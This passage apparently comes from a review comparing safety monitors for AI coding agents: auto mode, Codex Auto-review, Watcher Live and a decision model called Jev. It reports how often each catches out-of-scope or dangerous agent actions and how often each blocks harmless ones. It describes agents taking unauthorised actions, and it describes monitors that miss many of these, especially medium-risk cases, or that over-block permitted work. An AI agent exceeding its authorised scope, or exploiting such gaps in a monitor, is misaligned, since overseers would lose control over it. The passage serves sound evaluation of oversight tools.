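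Auto-review rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. Once Yang and colleagues had stated the rules, it gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. The researchers count these approvals as misses. On an expected-cost view, approving an unauthorised action can be right if it would do very little harm, provided the risk rating is accurate.

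Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor built much like auto mode. Fixed rules settle 55 percent of actions. A cheap model that errs toward escalating sends about 6 percent of all actions to a stronger model, and the system blocks fewer than one in 1,000. The stronger model therefore allows at least 98 percent of the actions it receives, so we can infer little about the final verdicts from the cheap model's caution.

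Watcher Live scores each action's expected severity from 1 to 10 and by default blocks at 6. On synthetic attacks inserted into real sessions, it blocked 92.9 percent of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and none with a severity of 1 to 3. These headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where a test of caution would be most informative. Apollo Research also used its evaluations to choose the models and thresholds, which tends to make the results look better. It writes that it tuned the monitor "conservatively" when scoring likely future harm, which again means making it reluctant to block, since such harm counts only if it clearly outweighs the benefit of continuing.

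*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 models that return probabilities without generating text. Beno works at Agent Approve, and the tests were for one of its products. The models scored synthetic tool calls against a list of rules. With one-sentence rules, the commercial model Jev detected 89.3 percent of violations and interrupted 30.6 percent of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised detection to 98.2 percent and cut interruptions of harmless actions to 4.8 percent. Most of the other models also improved on both measures. However, two language models agreed on 99.9 percent of the labels, which suggests that few of the cases were ambiguous.

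| Monitor | Who measured it | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Anthropic, its maker | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, classifier only | Ji and colleagues, independent | 30% | 32% |
| Auto mode | Yang and colleagues, independent | 46% | 37% |
| Codex Auto-review | Trębacz and colleagues, its makers | 90% | 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Yang and colleagues, independent | 7% | 10% |
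| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues, independent | 20% | 31% |
| Watcher Live | Apollo Research, its maker | 93% | 0% |
| Jev with examples | Beno, for a product that uses it | 98% | 4.8% |

The makers' figures all look much better than the independent ones. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since both independent studies in the table used the same ambiguous benchmark with its original requests. The three rows from Yang and colleagues don't rank the products fairly either, because each monitor judged its own agent's actions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had nine models judge the same 227 actions under one procedure. With the original requests, miss rates ranged from 29 to 87 percent. The set-up that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29 percent of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30 percent of the authorised ones.
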